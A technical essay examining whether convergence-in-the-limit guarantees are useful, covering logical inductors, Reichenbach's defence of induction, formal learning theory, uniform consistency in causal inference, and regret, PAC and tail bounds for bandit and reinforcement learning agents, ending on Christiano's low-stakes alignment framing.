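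The critic compared Newton's method, which uses a function's slope to move towards a root, with a method that tries the rational numbers one by one in an arbitrary order. Under suitable conditions both eventually get arbitrarily close to a root, so the second method meets the definition of convergence even though it isn't a useful way to find a root. The critic also imagined an engineer who stops the firm from admitting new traders after some enormous number $N$. The theorems about logical inductors would no longer apply, but nobody would see a different price in their lifetime.

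One defender replied that no learner could do better than non-uniform convergence, because two hypotheses that first differ at a late step look identical until then. Bayesian inference and structural risk minimization have the same limitation. If the firm stopped at trader $N$, it would keep its guarantees against the first $N$ traders. The property about lists of theorems, for example, needs only one trader for each list and each margin of error. The defender also thought the comparison with rational numbers was unfair, because trying every rational number will obviously approach a root, but it was far from obvious that a computable reasoner could meet the criterion at all.

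The critic answered that structural risk minimization orders its classes sensibly, from simple to rich, while the order of the firm's list is arbitrary. The defender held that the order always comes from outside the theory, from a judgement about which hypotheses are likely to matter, and that the designer of a logical inductor could just as well rank traders by program length.

Another participant found the limits more worrying here than elsewhere in computer science. A theorem about the long run is encouraging when good short-run behaviour usually comes with it. But there is no computable waiting time after which the prices of theorems are reliable, and the subtler properties are also guaranteed only eventually.

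Another commenter accepted that the criterion is pointwise but thought this was about as much as anyone could ask for. A single trader can enforce consistency among a growing set of sentences, try many strategies for finding proofs, and check many statistical patterns, and the market must eventually withstand all of this at once.

This commenter also showed that a natural uniform version is impossible. It would require, for every $\varepsilon$, a day after which no trader can multiply its wealth by more than $1+\varepsilon$. If three digits of π are so far out that no efficient method can find them, a good reasoner prices each of the 1,000 possibilities at about a tenth of a cent. But one of the infinitely many traders happens to have the right answer stored in its program, so it multiplies its money by about 1,000. This can happen after any given day because there are always later digits,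 and the factor is larger with more digits.

The commenter suggested asking instead for a separate limit on each trader's wealth, like a mistake bound, and pointed out that the algorithm already has one. The critic wasn't satisfied, and took the lack of uniform results as a sign that efficiently computable traders were the wrong framework. If a version with a well-chosen list performed well, that would be because of the list, not the criterion.

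The critic is right about the criterion, but the algorithm guarantees more.

### A limit on each trader's winnings

The wealth limit takes two lines to derive from the lemmas of Garrabrant and colleagues. Let $G$ be the net gain of the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$, on any day and in any world that is then plausible. The firm holds $2^{-(k+b)}$ of this gain, and its other copies can't have lost more than $2 between them. MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1. Hence

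$$2^{-(k+b)}\,G - 2 \ <\ 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G \ <\ 3\cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

For trader 20 with a budget of $10, the limit is about $3.2 billion. If the original trader never risks losing $10 from day 20 on, Budgeter doesn't change its trades from that day, so the limit applies to them. The limit doesn't depend on what the deductive process proves, and anyone with the firm's list can calculate it in advance.

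Even a limit of billions of dollars is useful, because a trader that reinvests its winnings would reach it quickly. Suppose trader 20 watches one list of theorems and has a budget of $1. Whenever the day's theorem costs 90 cents or less, it buys half as many shares as it has dollars, then waits for the proof before it bets again. Each win adds at least 5% to its money. Its winnings must stay below about $6.3 million, and 321 wins would exceed that, so it can win at most 320 of these bets. (To be continuous, the trader must also make smaller bets at slightly higher prices, but these don't raise the maximum.) As with the weighted vote over infinitely many experts, the maximum varies only with the logarithm of the starting weight.

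This is a kind of mistake bound, but it does not limit when the mistakes happen. It also does not count errors that the inductor makes while the trader is waiting for a proof. If one proof takes a million years to appear, the inductor could misprice every later theorem on the list in the meantime, and the trader would still have made only one bet.

A trader that takes no risk doesn't have to wait, and in that case the limit does produce a deadline. Suppose that on each day $n$, the first trader on the firm's list takes the proved theorems it has had time to look up and buys $2^n$ shares of each one that costs 90 cents or less. Each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the budget never restricts the trader. With $k = b = 1$, its winnings must stay below $12. One mispriced theorem on day 7 would earn it at least $12.80, so from day 7 on, the algorithm charges more than 90 cents for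 every proved theorem the trader has had time to look up. But a user could get the same information by reading the list of proved theorems. To buy a theorem that hasn't been proved yet, the trader has to risk money, and no program can calculate when the proof will arrive.

The limit also depends on the order of the list. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits. If the list runs from short programs to long ones, a trader with a 100-bit program may not join until about day $10^{30}$, and the reinvesting trader's count of winning bets rises to about $2\times10^{31}$. If instead, as the defender suggests, each program of $L$ bits joins on day $L$ with weight $2^{-(L+b)}$ (using a code in which no program is the beginning of another), the limit becomes $3\cdot2^{L+b}$ and the count falls to about 1,460. The criterion does not require such an order, and other logical inductors may let the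 same trader win any finite amount first.

The starting weights can even affect long-run behavior. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that consults a logical inductor to choose between $5 and $10, and wants only the larger sum. For some logical inductors, the agent doesn't settle on the $10. The example resembles the standard construction except that one trader starts with most of the wealth. Suppose this trader bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly, and the bet is canceled if the agent takes the $5. The agent then takes the $5, so the trader keeps its money for the next round. The inductor's wrong prediction about the $10 can persist forever without violating the criterion, because no other trader gets a chance to profit from it.

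### The limiting beliefs fail the criterion

Imagine a market that quotes the limiting prices of a logical inductor from the first day and never changes them. It would give every theorem probability 1 from the start, and its prices would be perfectly coherent. A trader could nevertheless exploit it. (No program can compute these prices, so this market would not count as a logical inductor anyway, but the exploitation is a separate problem.)

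Suppose the language includes a name for an infinite sequence of bits that the axioms don't constrain. For each $m$, there are $2^m$ sentences that each specify the first $m$ bits in a different way. Exactly one is true, so their prices add up to $1 and at least one costs at most $2^{-m}$ dollars. The trader goes through all these sentences for $m = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ Each day it sells what it holds and spends $1 on the next sentence.

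Because prices never change, the trader always gets its dollar back, and its net worth never falls below −$1. At $m = 20$, the sentence it buys costs about a ten-thousandth of a cent or less per share, so its dollar buys at least a million shares. No proof will ever rule this sentence out, so in some plausible world those shares are worth at least a million dollars. At later stages the trader's plausible worth rises without limit, so by definition it exploits the market, even though it never makes an actual profit.

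The standard algorithm avoids being exploited by this trader by adjusting its prices in response to what the firm's traders are about to buy. So the criterion restricts how beliefs change over time as well as what they converge to. Even the limiting beliefs would fail the criterion if the reasoner held them unchanged every day, so we can't use it to score the reasoner's beliefs on a single day.

Researchers have considered narrower definitions of exploitation, under which the limiting beliefs would satisfy the criterion. One counts a trader's gains only if the worlds in which they are unlimited have positive probability, which excludes the trader above. Another requires the trader's worth to grow to infinity, not just reach ever higher peaks. The second change doesn't seem to be enough, because a trader could buy and keep small amounts of longer and longer conjunctions of sentences, whose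 prices fall so fast that the trader would become infinitely rich if all the sentences were true.

### Stronger traders and slower clocks

The choice of polynomial time is a convention, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that stricter limits on the traders would yield less capable inductors with better running times. A designer could instead require resistance to exponential-time traders. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that an ordinary logical inductor already contains an inductor with this resistance. We get it by reading the prices and the list of proved theorems only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, with the $n$th reading on day $2^{2^n}$.

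The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an exponential-time trader could exploit the selected prices, with a running time of at most $c\cdot 2^{n^c}$ on its $n$th day for some constant $c$. An ordinary trader can wait until day $2^{2^n}$ to make that trader's $n$th-day trades. Since $2^n$ grows faster than $n^c$, $2^{2^n}$ is far greater than the exponential-time trader's running time for large $n$, so the imitation takes only time polynomial in the day number. The ordinary trader would then exploit the original market, which is impossible.

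The stronger guarantee requires no new algorithm, but it requires a much longer wait. The fifth reading comes on about day 4.3 billion and the sixth on about day $1.8\times10^{19}$. The guarantee against exponential-time traders applies only to the limit of these readings.

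## Is a guarantee without a deadline worth having?

The dispute over logical induction, with its comparison to a root-finding method that converges but is useless in practice, has an older counterpart in philosophy. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we cannot justify reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A deductive argument can't justify it because the conclusion goes beyond the evidence, and an inductive argument would be circular. In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but argued that induction is still the best means to a particular goal, which he defined entirely in terms of convergence.

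### Reichenbach's argument

Suppose we toss a coin repeatedly and track the share of heads. Reichenbach wants to find the value that this share approaches in the long run, if there is one. His rule is to assume that the share so far will persist, within some chosen margin, and to correct the assumption as more results come in. If the share has a limit, the rule's estimates eventually come within the margin of it and stay there. No method can find a limit that doesn't exist, so anyone who wants to find the limit has nothing to lose by using the rule.

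Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, gives Reichenbach's answer to the objection that some other method, such as crystal gazing, could succeed where induction fails. If a crystal gazer were consistently right, that would be a regularity, and we could infer by induction that she would keep being right.

None of this establishes when the estimates become good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* works through a sequence that starts with two heads and two tails. After three tosses, with a margin of five percentage points, the rule puts the long-run share of heads between 62% and 72%. The fourth toss brings the share down to 50%, so the estimate has to change. If there is a limit, such corrections must eventually end, but nobody can work out when, because any opening run of tosses is compatible with any limit.

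Critics quote the economist John Maynard Keynes's line that "in the long run we are all dead". The encyclopedia replies that a method that fails in the long run fails in the short run too, so convergence is a minimum requirement. This is true only if short-run success means reaching the right answer by some date and keeping it forever. Someone who will toss a coin only a thousand times loses nothing if her method would go wrong at toss 1,001.

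We can get a deadline by assuming more. If the tosses are independent and the chance of heads never changes, Hoeffding's inequality shows that after 738 tosses, the observed share of heads will be within five percentage points of the true chance with at least 95% probability, whatever the coin's bias. Reichenbach assumed only that a limit exists, which is too weak to give a number of tosses.

A more damaging objection is that infinitely many rules pass Reichenbach's test. Adding any correction that shrinks to zero to his estimate gives another rule that converges to the same limit. In the encyclopedia's example, the correction is $(1-2f)/n$, where $f$ is the share of heads after $n$ tosses. After one toss that lands heads, Reichenbach's rule gives 100% and the corrected rule gives 0%. After five tosses with three heads, they give 60% and 56%. Other rules can disagree with Reichenbach's for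 as long as we like. A rule that gives 90% for the first billion tosses and the observed share after that also converges to the same limit.

Reichenbach knew about these rivals but preferred his own rule because it was simpler to handle, which he considered a matter of convenience, not truth. The philosopher Franz Huber compares this choice to the one in deductive logic, where several systems of rules serve equally well. But those systems all allow the same inferences, whereas two convergent rules can disagree at every stage that anyone will ever reach. Salmon considered the excess of rules a serious defect, though he thought the argument had a valid core. In *Discussion*, a reply to Salmon's attempt to rescue the argument, Hacking describes Reichenbach as holding that a rule is sensible only if it converges. Used this way, the convergence requirement can exclude a rule that answers "90%"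 forever, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining rules to use.

### Questions that no method can settle by a deadline

Formal learning theory studies which questions a method can answer correctly as observations accumulate. Philosophers in this field, including Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte, defend limit guarantees on the grounds that some questions allow no stronger guarantee.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates this with an ornithologist who examines ravens one by one and asks whether all the ravens she observes will be black. A bold method answers "yes" until a non-black raven appears, then switches to "no" for good. It always ends up with the right answer, but there may be no signal that it has done so. A sceptical method gives no answer until it sees a counterexample, then answers "no". It never makes a mistake, but if every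 raven is black, it never answers the question.

As with the sequences that switch from 0 to 1 at an unknown step, no method can guarantee the right answer by a deadline. Someone who insists on a deadline must either give up the question or find further assumptions that narrow the possibilities.

A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite set of observations will contradict it. There is a theorem that a method can settle a question in the limit exactly when each possible answer is equivalent to a finite or countable list of refutable hypotheses joined by "or". For example, suppose that all but finitely many swans are the same colour, either white or black, and the question is which. No finite evidence contradicts either answer, because any finite number of birds could be exceptions. But "all but finitely many are white" means that at most one swan is black, or at most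 two, or at most three, and so on, and each of these is refutable. A method that changes its answer whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour will eventually settle on the right one.

In the swan example, as with the sequences that contain finitely many 1s, new observations can contradict the method any number of times, so even the number of times it changes its answer has no limit that holds in every case.

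This is a good reply to Keynes, since it is unreasonable to fault a method for lacking a property that no method could have. It doesn't answer the objection about rival rules, because a method can still do anything before it settles. The Stanford entry therefore adds another goal, to change one's mind as few times as possible. The bold method changes its mind at most once. Suppose a method instead answers "no" after seeing only black ravens. It must eventually switch to "yes", in case all ravens are black, and then a white raven may force it to switch back. So a method limited to one change may answer "yes" or withhold judgement while it has seen only black ravens, but it may not answer "no".

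Schulte applied the same idea to particle physics, with a method that infers conservation laws from observed reactions. For $n$ known particles, the method revises its laws at most $n$ times. On current evidence, its laws make the same predictions as the ones physicists adopted, such as conservation of charge and baryon number.

The added goal restricts what an ornithologist may conclude from black ravens, but not how many she needs to see first. The Stanford entry allows a method to withhold judgement, and moving from no opinion to an opinion doesn't count as a change of mind. An ornithologist who waits for a billion black ravens before she generalizes will therefore also change her mind at most once. The entry's claim that the goal changes the theory from one with no advice about the short run to one with a complete prescription is too strong.

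The advice also depends on which possibilities the inquirer takes seriously. Nelson Goodman asked why seeing green emeralds should lead us to expect more green ones rather than a switch to blue after some date. If the only possibilities are "always green" and "green until some date, then blue", minimizing changes of mind favours "always green". According to the Stanford entry, the same kind of analysis can favour predicting the switch when the set of possibilities is different.

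### Lin's modes of convergence

Some questions don't allow even an eventual guarantee. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, gives the example of whether all ravens are black, including those that nobody will ever see. A demon might always hide a white raven behind the observer's back. That world and one with no white ravens produce the same observations, so no method converges to the truth in both. A Bayesian has the same problem, because evidence never changes the ratio between her probabilities for the two worlds. If she starts with 1% on each, an endless run of black ravens will bring both towards 50%.

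Lin's response is to look for the best kind of convergence that the problem allows. The ideal would be a deadline that holds in every possible world, and the next best an eventual guarantee in every world. Where both are impossible, we should look for something weaker. Lin combines three standards for where a method converges with three for how it converges. A stable method never abandons the true answer once it has given it. A perfectly monotonic method also never gives a false answer, though it may withhold judgement. A method converges on a maximal domain if no other method converges in all the same worlds and more. For the question about all ravens, methods can achieve four of the nine combinations:

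| Where the method converges | No further requirement | Stable | Perfectly monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | no | no | no |
| Almost everywhere, on a maximal domain | yes | yes | no |
| Almost everywhere | yes | yes | no |

"Almost everywhere" has a topological meaning here. Among the worlds where a given answer is true, a method's failures are negligible if any finite run of observations could continue in a way that rules out failure for good. When the question is whether all ravens are black, a method that generalizes from black ravens fails only if a white raven stays hidden forever. These failures are negligible among the worlds where the answer is "no", because a visible white raven could have followed any run of black ones. A method that always answers "no" fails in every world where the answer is "yes", as does a permanent sceptic, so their failures among those worlds are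 not negligible.

Stability rules out a method that answers "no" after some black ravens and "yes" after more, because if a white raven then appeared, the method would have abandoned the true answer. Lin proves that only methods that generalize from black ravens to all ravens achieve the best available combination, which is stable convergence almost everywhere on a maximal domain.

Lin argues that the best methods for any problem must achieve the highest available mode of convergence, if there is a single highest one. This gives some short-run advice, since no number of black ravens can then justify the conclusion that some raven isn't black. But Lin leaves open whether any method that meets this standard is better than the rest. The ornithologist who waits for a billion black ravens before generalizing meets it, and so does one who generalizes from the first. Lin's argument therefore supports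 using some method from an infinite family, but not holding any particular belief after, say, a thousand ravens.

It also requires us to accept that higher modes in the table are better, which Lin openly calls a value judgement. A sceptic could reject it, because a topologically negligible set of worlds need not be improbable. Someone who is 99% sure that a white raven is hiding somewhere has little reason to care that such worlds are negligible in Lin's sense. Lin's Bayesian version of the argument implies that this person's prior is bad for this problem, but that also depends on the value judgement.

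### Causal inference from a finite sample

Statisticians call a method pointwise consistent if, under each possible distribution of the data, its chance of a serious error tends to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if the largest of these chances across all distributions also tends to zero. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) showed that causal inference procedures can be pointwise consistent without being uniformly consistent. Richard Scheines and Peter Spirtes, who co-wrote the paper, had helped develop those procedures.

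In one of their examples, $X$ is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, $Y$ is a later measure of disease, and $Z$ stands for everything that might influence both. The researcher observes $X$ and $Y$ but not $Z$. With every variable scaled to have variance 1, the model is

$$X = aZ + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = bX + cZ + \text{noise},$$

so the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is $b + ac$. The researcher wants to know whether $b$, the effect of smoking, is zero. If $b = 0.72$, $a = 0.9$ and $c = -0.8$, smoking has a large effect, but the hidden factor cancels it exactly and the correlation is zero.

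The procedures exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are never independent merely because influences cancel. Exact cancellation requires $b = -ac$, and the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that satisfy this equation have total volume zero. Under faithfulness, a zero correlation implies that smoking has no effect. A simple test therefore returns "no effect" if the observed correlation is smaller than $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, where $n$ is the sample size, and "no conclusion" otherwise. This test is pointwise consistent because the threshold eventually drops below any nonzero true correlation, and the test then stops wrongly returning "no effect".

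Faithfulness doesn't exclude near-cancellation, though. If $c$ is −0.79, the correlation is 0.009, and the researcher will probably conclude from the test that smoking is harmless until her sample reaches about 150,000 people. If $c$ is −0.7999, the correlation is 0.00009, and she needs about 2.7 billion people. The effect of smoking is 0.72 in both cases. For any sample size, some value of $c$ would probably make the test give the wrong result, and the researcher can't check $c$ because she doesn't observe $Z$.

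Robins and colleagues prove that no uniformly consistent test exists in their main examples, and that no valid confidence interval for the effect can narrow down to the truth. For linear models with normally distributed variables, they show that measuring more variables doesn't solve the problem as long as others might remain hidden. If the researcher doesn't know the time order of events, uniform consistency can fail even with no hidden variables.

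A researcher with 10,000 observations and a correlation near zero knows that her method would eventually be right, but not whether 10,000 is enough, because the required number depends on the distribution she is trying to learn about. A Bayesian can do better if she relies on her prior. With a fixed, smooth prior that gives some probability to there being no hidden confounding, the near-cancellations that could mislead her at sample size $n$ become less probable as $n$ grows. But if she considers the absence of confounding very improbable relative to her sample size, the evidence never becomes decisive.

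A randomized experiment removes the difficulty. If the researcher could assign $X$ at random, $Z$ would no longer influence it, and any association between $X$ and $Y$ would be due to the effect of $X$. Uniformly consistent tests for associations exist.

When an experiment is impossible, researchers can make a stronger assumption instead. Zhang (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, prefers uniform consistency because it limits the worst-case error at a finite sample size, and recovers it by strengthening faithfulness. Roughly, strong faithfulness requires every nonzero correlation to be at least a certain size. If that size is 0.05 in the smoking example, 20,000 observations keep the chance of wrongly declaring smoking harmless below one in 10,000. The researcher then has a deadline, but she can't confirm the assumption from those observations, because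 they are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.00009 from zero.

Spirtes and Zhang (2015), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, warn that strong faithfulness may well be false in many fields. They make a considerably weaker assumption and still obtain a uniformly consistent estimator for linear models with normally distributed variables. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) adds that, under the weaker assumption, estimates of causal structure are uniformly consistent only in a weakened sense.

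### Where the two sides agree

Critics of limit guarantees have good reason to accept that these results can correct mistakes about what is possible. Statisticians commonly believed that nobody could consistently learn about causal effects from observational data if there might be hidden confounders. The pointwise results showed that this was wrong under faithfulness, at least for some distributions. Robins and colleagues still list search methods without uniform consistency among the options for observational studies, alongside measuring more confounders and calculating how much hidden confounding would change the answer. They call all these options controversial.

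Defenders accept that convergence doesn't certify the current answer. The Stanford entry says that we may never be certain that a method has reached the truth, even when we are certain that it will. A limit theorem can still be a good reason to reject a method that never converges, or to keep working on a question that looked hopeless. But without a further assumption about the world, someone with 10,000 observations can't use the theorem to determine how confident to be in her answer.

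## What does a regret bound say about an agent's worst errors?

A regret bound limits the learner's total regret after any number of rounds $T$, whereas the limit theorems of the previous section give no bound for any particular sample size. Regret is sublinear if the average regret per round tends to zero, as it does when total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

### The bound for weighted experts

The weighted vote from the section on mistake bounds has a smoother version that allows any loss between 0 and 1. Each of $N$ experts starts with weight $1/N$. The learner follows one expert in each round, choosing at random in proportion to the weights. It then sees every expert's loss $\ell$ and multiplies that expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate the designer sets beforehand.

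Let $L$ be the learner's expected total loss and $L^*$ the best expert's. The total weight can't fall below the best expert's own weight, $\frac1N e^{-\eta L^*}$. By an inequality of Hoeffding's, it also can't exceed $e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}$ after $T$ rounds. Comparing the two gives

$$L - L^* \ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8},$$

and the best choice of $\eta$ turns the right-hand side into $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$.

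For 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 1,858 units of loss, or an average of less than 0.002 per round. It holds even if an adversary chooses the losses.

Now suppose that one kind of error causes a loss of 10,000 units, while ordinary errors still cause a loss of at most 1. The theorem requires losses between 0 and 1, so we divide every loss by 10,000, apply the theorem, and multiply the resulting bound by 10,000, which gives about 18.6 million units. If the best expert never errs, the learner could make about 1,750 of the 10,000-unit errors and an ordinary error in each remaining round without violating the bound. To get the bound on average regret per round back below 0.002, we would need $10^{14}$ rounds.

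Even then the bound would not rule out a single disaster. With at least two experts and three rounds, $(T/2)\ln N$ is greater than 1, so the bound exceeds the largest loss a single error can cause, however large that loss is.

The experts can also start with unequal weights. If expert $i$ has prior weight $w_i$, the same argument limits the regret against that expert, with $\ln(1/w_i)$ in place of $\ln N$. The best learning rate would give $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/w_i)}$, but the designer doesn't know which expert to tune it for. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8/T}$ gives a slightly worse bound that holds for all experts at once:

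$$\sqrt{T/8}\,\big(1 + \ln(1/w_i)\big).$$

Over a million rounds, this bound is about 600 units for an expert with weight 1/2, 2,800 for one with weight 1/1000 and 245,000 for one with weight $2^{-1000}$. The list of experts can now be infinite, and the bound is pointwise. The user can calculate the bound for any expert in advance, but she doesn't know which expert will be best.

### When the agent sees only its own results

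A doctor who prescribes one drug doesn't find out how the patient would have done on another. The simplest model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among $K$ actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the action it takes. The gap $\Delta$ of an action is how far its average reward falls below the best action's. Regret is the sum of the gaps of the actions taken.

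One standard bound, which goes back to Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins in 1985, is pointwise. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, the expected regret of the best algorithms grows like $(2/\Delta)\ln T$, summed over the inferior actions. Each problem therefore has its own constant, and the constant has no upper limit. An algorithm can beat this growth rate on some problems only by doing much worse on others. The other standard bound, called the minimax bound, is uniform because it is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ regardless of the gaps $\Delta$.

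For two actions and a million rounds, the logarithmic formula gives:

| Gap | $(2/\Delta)\ln T$ | Regret from always taking the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 276 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,763 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 27,631 | 1,000 |

In the last row the formula exceeds the most that the agent could lose, so it is useless at this horizon. Tiny gaps are hard to detect, but the agent loses little per round by missing them, and large gaps are easy to detect. The hardest problems have intermediate gaps, around 0.005 here. The minimax bound is about 1,400 times a constant in every row. The user can calculate it beforehand, but to calculate the logarithmic bound she would need to know the rewards, because it depends on the gaps between them.

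### Rare runs with enormous regret

Expected regret is an average over all possible runs. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies how regret varies between runs for algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins bound. For many kinds of reward, including normally distributed ones, the probability that regret exceeds $x$ is roughly $1/x$ (ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of $x$), for $x$ up to a fixed fraction of the number of rounds $T$. Over a million rounds, the chance of losing on the order of a million units is therefore something like one in a million. The possibility of such a loss adds only about one unit to expected regret, so minimizing the average does little to prevent it.

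Such a loss usually starts when the best action happens to return poor rewards in its first few trials, so the agent rarely tries it again. This takes only about $\ln T$ unlucky rewards, and the chance of that many in a row is a power of $1/T$. Overrating a bad action for most of the run would take on the order of $T$ lucky rewards, which is exponentially unlikely.

The tail is lighter when each reward is either a success or a failure. For the algorithm that Fan and Glynn analyse most closely, the probability falls like $x^{-\kappa}$ with $\kappa = \ln(1-p)/\ln(1-q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the success rates of the best and second-best actions. $\kappa$ is about 3.3 when the rates are 90% and 50%, but only 1.03 when they are 51% and 50%, which makes the tail almost as heavy as before.

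An algorithm can also do badly on average if the designer misjudges the rewards. Suppose the algorithm is designed for a variance of 1, but the best action's rewards have a higher variance. Fan and Glynn show that expected regret can then grow like a power of $T$, with an exponent that approaches 1 as the variance increases. As a remedy, they propose exploring more. If the designer's assumptions are right, doubling the exploration roughly doubles the expected regret but reduces the chance of losing more than 100,000 units from about one in 100,000 to about one in ten billion.

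*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends this analysis to much broader classes of rewards. When rewards take finitely many known values, the paper gives the exact tail exponent for an optimal algorithm. When rewards can lie anywhere in a known range, it proves that the tail is no heavier than about $1/x$, but how much lighter it is remains open.

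### Errors that never stop

In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy through each episode, and its shortfall is the difference between the best policy's expected reward and that of the policy it follows. A PAC bound allows the agent to fall short by $\varepsilon/2$ forever, and a regret bound allows it to use the worst possible policy infinitely often. For example, suppose an agent uses the worst policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best policy in all the others. It uses the worst policy 1,000 times in the first million episodes, but its regret, the total shortfall over $T$ episodes, grows only like $\sqrt{T}$.

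Common algorithms keep returning to bad actions. They add a bonus to each action's estimated value to encourage exploration. While an action goes untried, its bonus grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, and eventually it is large enough that the agent tries the action again.

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound for small $\varepsilon$ on all two-action problems. To satisfy the PAC bound, an agent must eventually abandon an action that looks slightly inferior. In another problem the same action is the best one, but with positive probability it produces the same disappointing results at first. The agent then abandons it there too and loses a fixed amount in every later round, so its expected regret grows in proportion to $T$.

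Their alternative, Uniform-PAC, accepts a small probability $\delta$ of permanent failure. Let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of episodes in which the shortfall exceeds $\varepsilon$. An algorithm is Uniform-PAC if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$N_\varepsilon \ \le\ F(1/\varepsilon, \ln(1/\delta)) \quad\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ at once},$$

where $F$ is a polynomial that may also depend on the size of the problem. An ordinary PAC bound covers only one $\varepsilon$, which the designer chooses in advance. Covering all of them rules out both a permanent shortfall of $\varepsilon/2$ and an endless series of severe errors.

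A bound on $N_\varepsilon$ that holds for every $\varepsilon$ also limits regret. If $N_\varepsilon$ is at most $C/\varepsilon^2$ for every $\varepsilon$, the $k$-th largest shortfall is at most $\sqrt{C/k}$. The $T$ largest shortfalls then sum to at most $2\sqrt{CT}$, so the regret over any $T$ episodes is also at most $2\sqrt{CT}$. Dann and colleagues give an algorithm with this kind of guarantee. Its bonuses depend on how often the agent has tried an action and no longer grow with the total number of episodes.

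*Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a Uniform-PAC guarantee still doesn't restrict the order of the errors, so an agent can use a very bad policy in some late episode. The paper proposes a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall in every round $t$ is at most some function $F(\delta,t)$. The best achievable rate for $F$ is about $1/\sqrt{t}$.

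In bandit problems, an agent can achieve this rate by permanently dropping any action that is clearly worse than another. For one such method, the bound is a constant times $\sqrt{K\ln(Kt/\delta)/t}$. With a constant of 1, ten actions and $\delta = 0.001$, the bound allows a shortfall of 1 unit for about the first 140 rounds and only 0.015 in round one million. The user can therefore calculate the round after which no action will fall short by more than a chosen amount. Liu and colleagues show that the same guarantee implies regret bounds of both standard kinds, up to logarithmic factors. Algorithms that always take the action with the highest plausible reward can't achieve the $1/\sqrt{t}$ rate.

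With probability up to $\delta$, though, the agent may permanently drop the best action. A small shortfall also doesn't rule out a disaster, because it is an average over everything that could happen in the round. In the units of the earlier example, a policy with an extra one-in-a-million chance of a 10,000-unit error has a shortfall of 0.01.

### Models that leave part of the world open

The bandit and reinforcement learning bounds so far assume that each action has fixed probabilities of producing each outcome, given the state of the environment. An exact description of the physical world in these terms would need an astronomical number of states. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, therefore let a model be partly silent. For each action, it specifies a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round Nature may pick any distribution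 in the set, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. A model for a household robot might give precise probabilities for how furniture moves but only a wide range for what people do. (Appel and Kosoy elsewhere call reasoning with such sets infra-Bayesianism.)

The value of a model $M$ is the best expected reward that the agent could secure if Nature always chose the worst permitted distribution:

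$$V(M) = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbf{E}_\mu[\text{reward}].$$

Regret against $M$ is $T\cdot V(M)$ minus the agent's expected total reward, in the worst environment consistent with $M$. Suppose one true model implies that a self-driving car can average a reward of at least 0.6 on the motorway whatever other drivers do, and another implies at least 0.4 on the back roads. If regret is sublinear, the car's average reward will approach 0.6 or better, but it isn't guaranteed to approach 0.9 even if the back roads would have given that every day. Appel and Kosoy avoid comparing the agent with the best policy in hindsight because, in some problems of this kind, regret against that policy must grow exponentially with episode length.

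The agent's predictions come from a market, as in logical induction. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the market's predictions stay far from it, and one extra bettor profits if the market is too optimistic about rewards. The prices keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so none can profit indefinitely. With 1,000 models and $\delta = 0.001$, the market's total prediction error relative to any true model is at most about 14.5 with probability 99.9%, regardless of the number of rounds. The market's total over-optimism may still grow like $\sqrt{T}$.

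For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the resulting regret over $T$ episodes is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound in earlier work grows like $T^{2/3}$. The value of an episode is at most 1, and with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the average regret falls below 0.1 after about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether any efficient algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

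This approach weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, because the agent's guarantee still requires some model in the class to be true. A designer can always include the model "anything can happen", but its value is only the worst possible reward. For a useful guarantee, she needs a true model that rules out enough bad outcomes. Each model also allows the same set of distributions in every round. If an early action could ruin all later rounds, a true model would have to allow for ruined outcomes from the start, and its value would be low.

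### Low stakes and high stakes

The safety a regret bound provides depends on how much harm a few decisions can do. In *low stakes alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Let $\rho$ be the largest loss one decision can cause if the system behaves well afterwards, and let $k$ be the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on new data. Christiano aims to keep the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with an aligned system, to at most a constant times $\rho k\sqrt{T}$.

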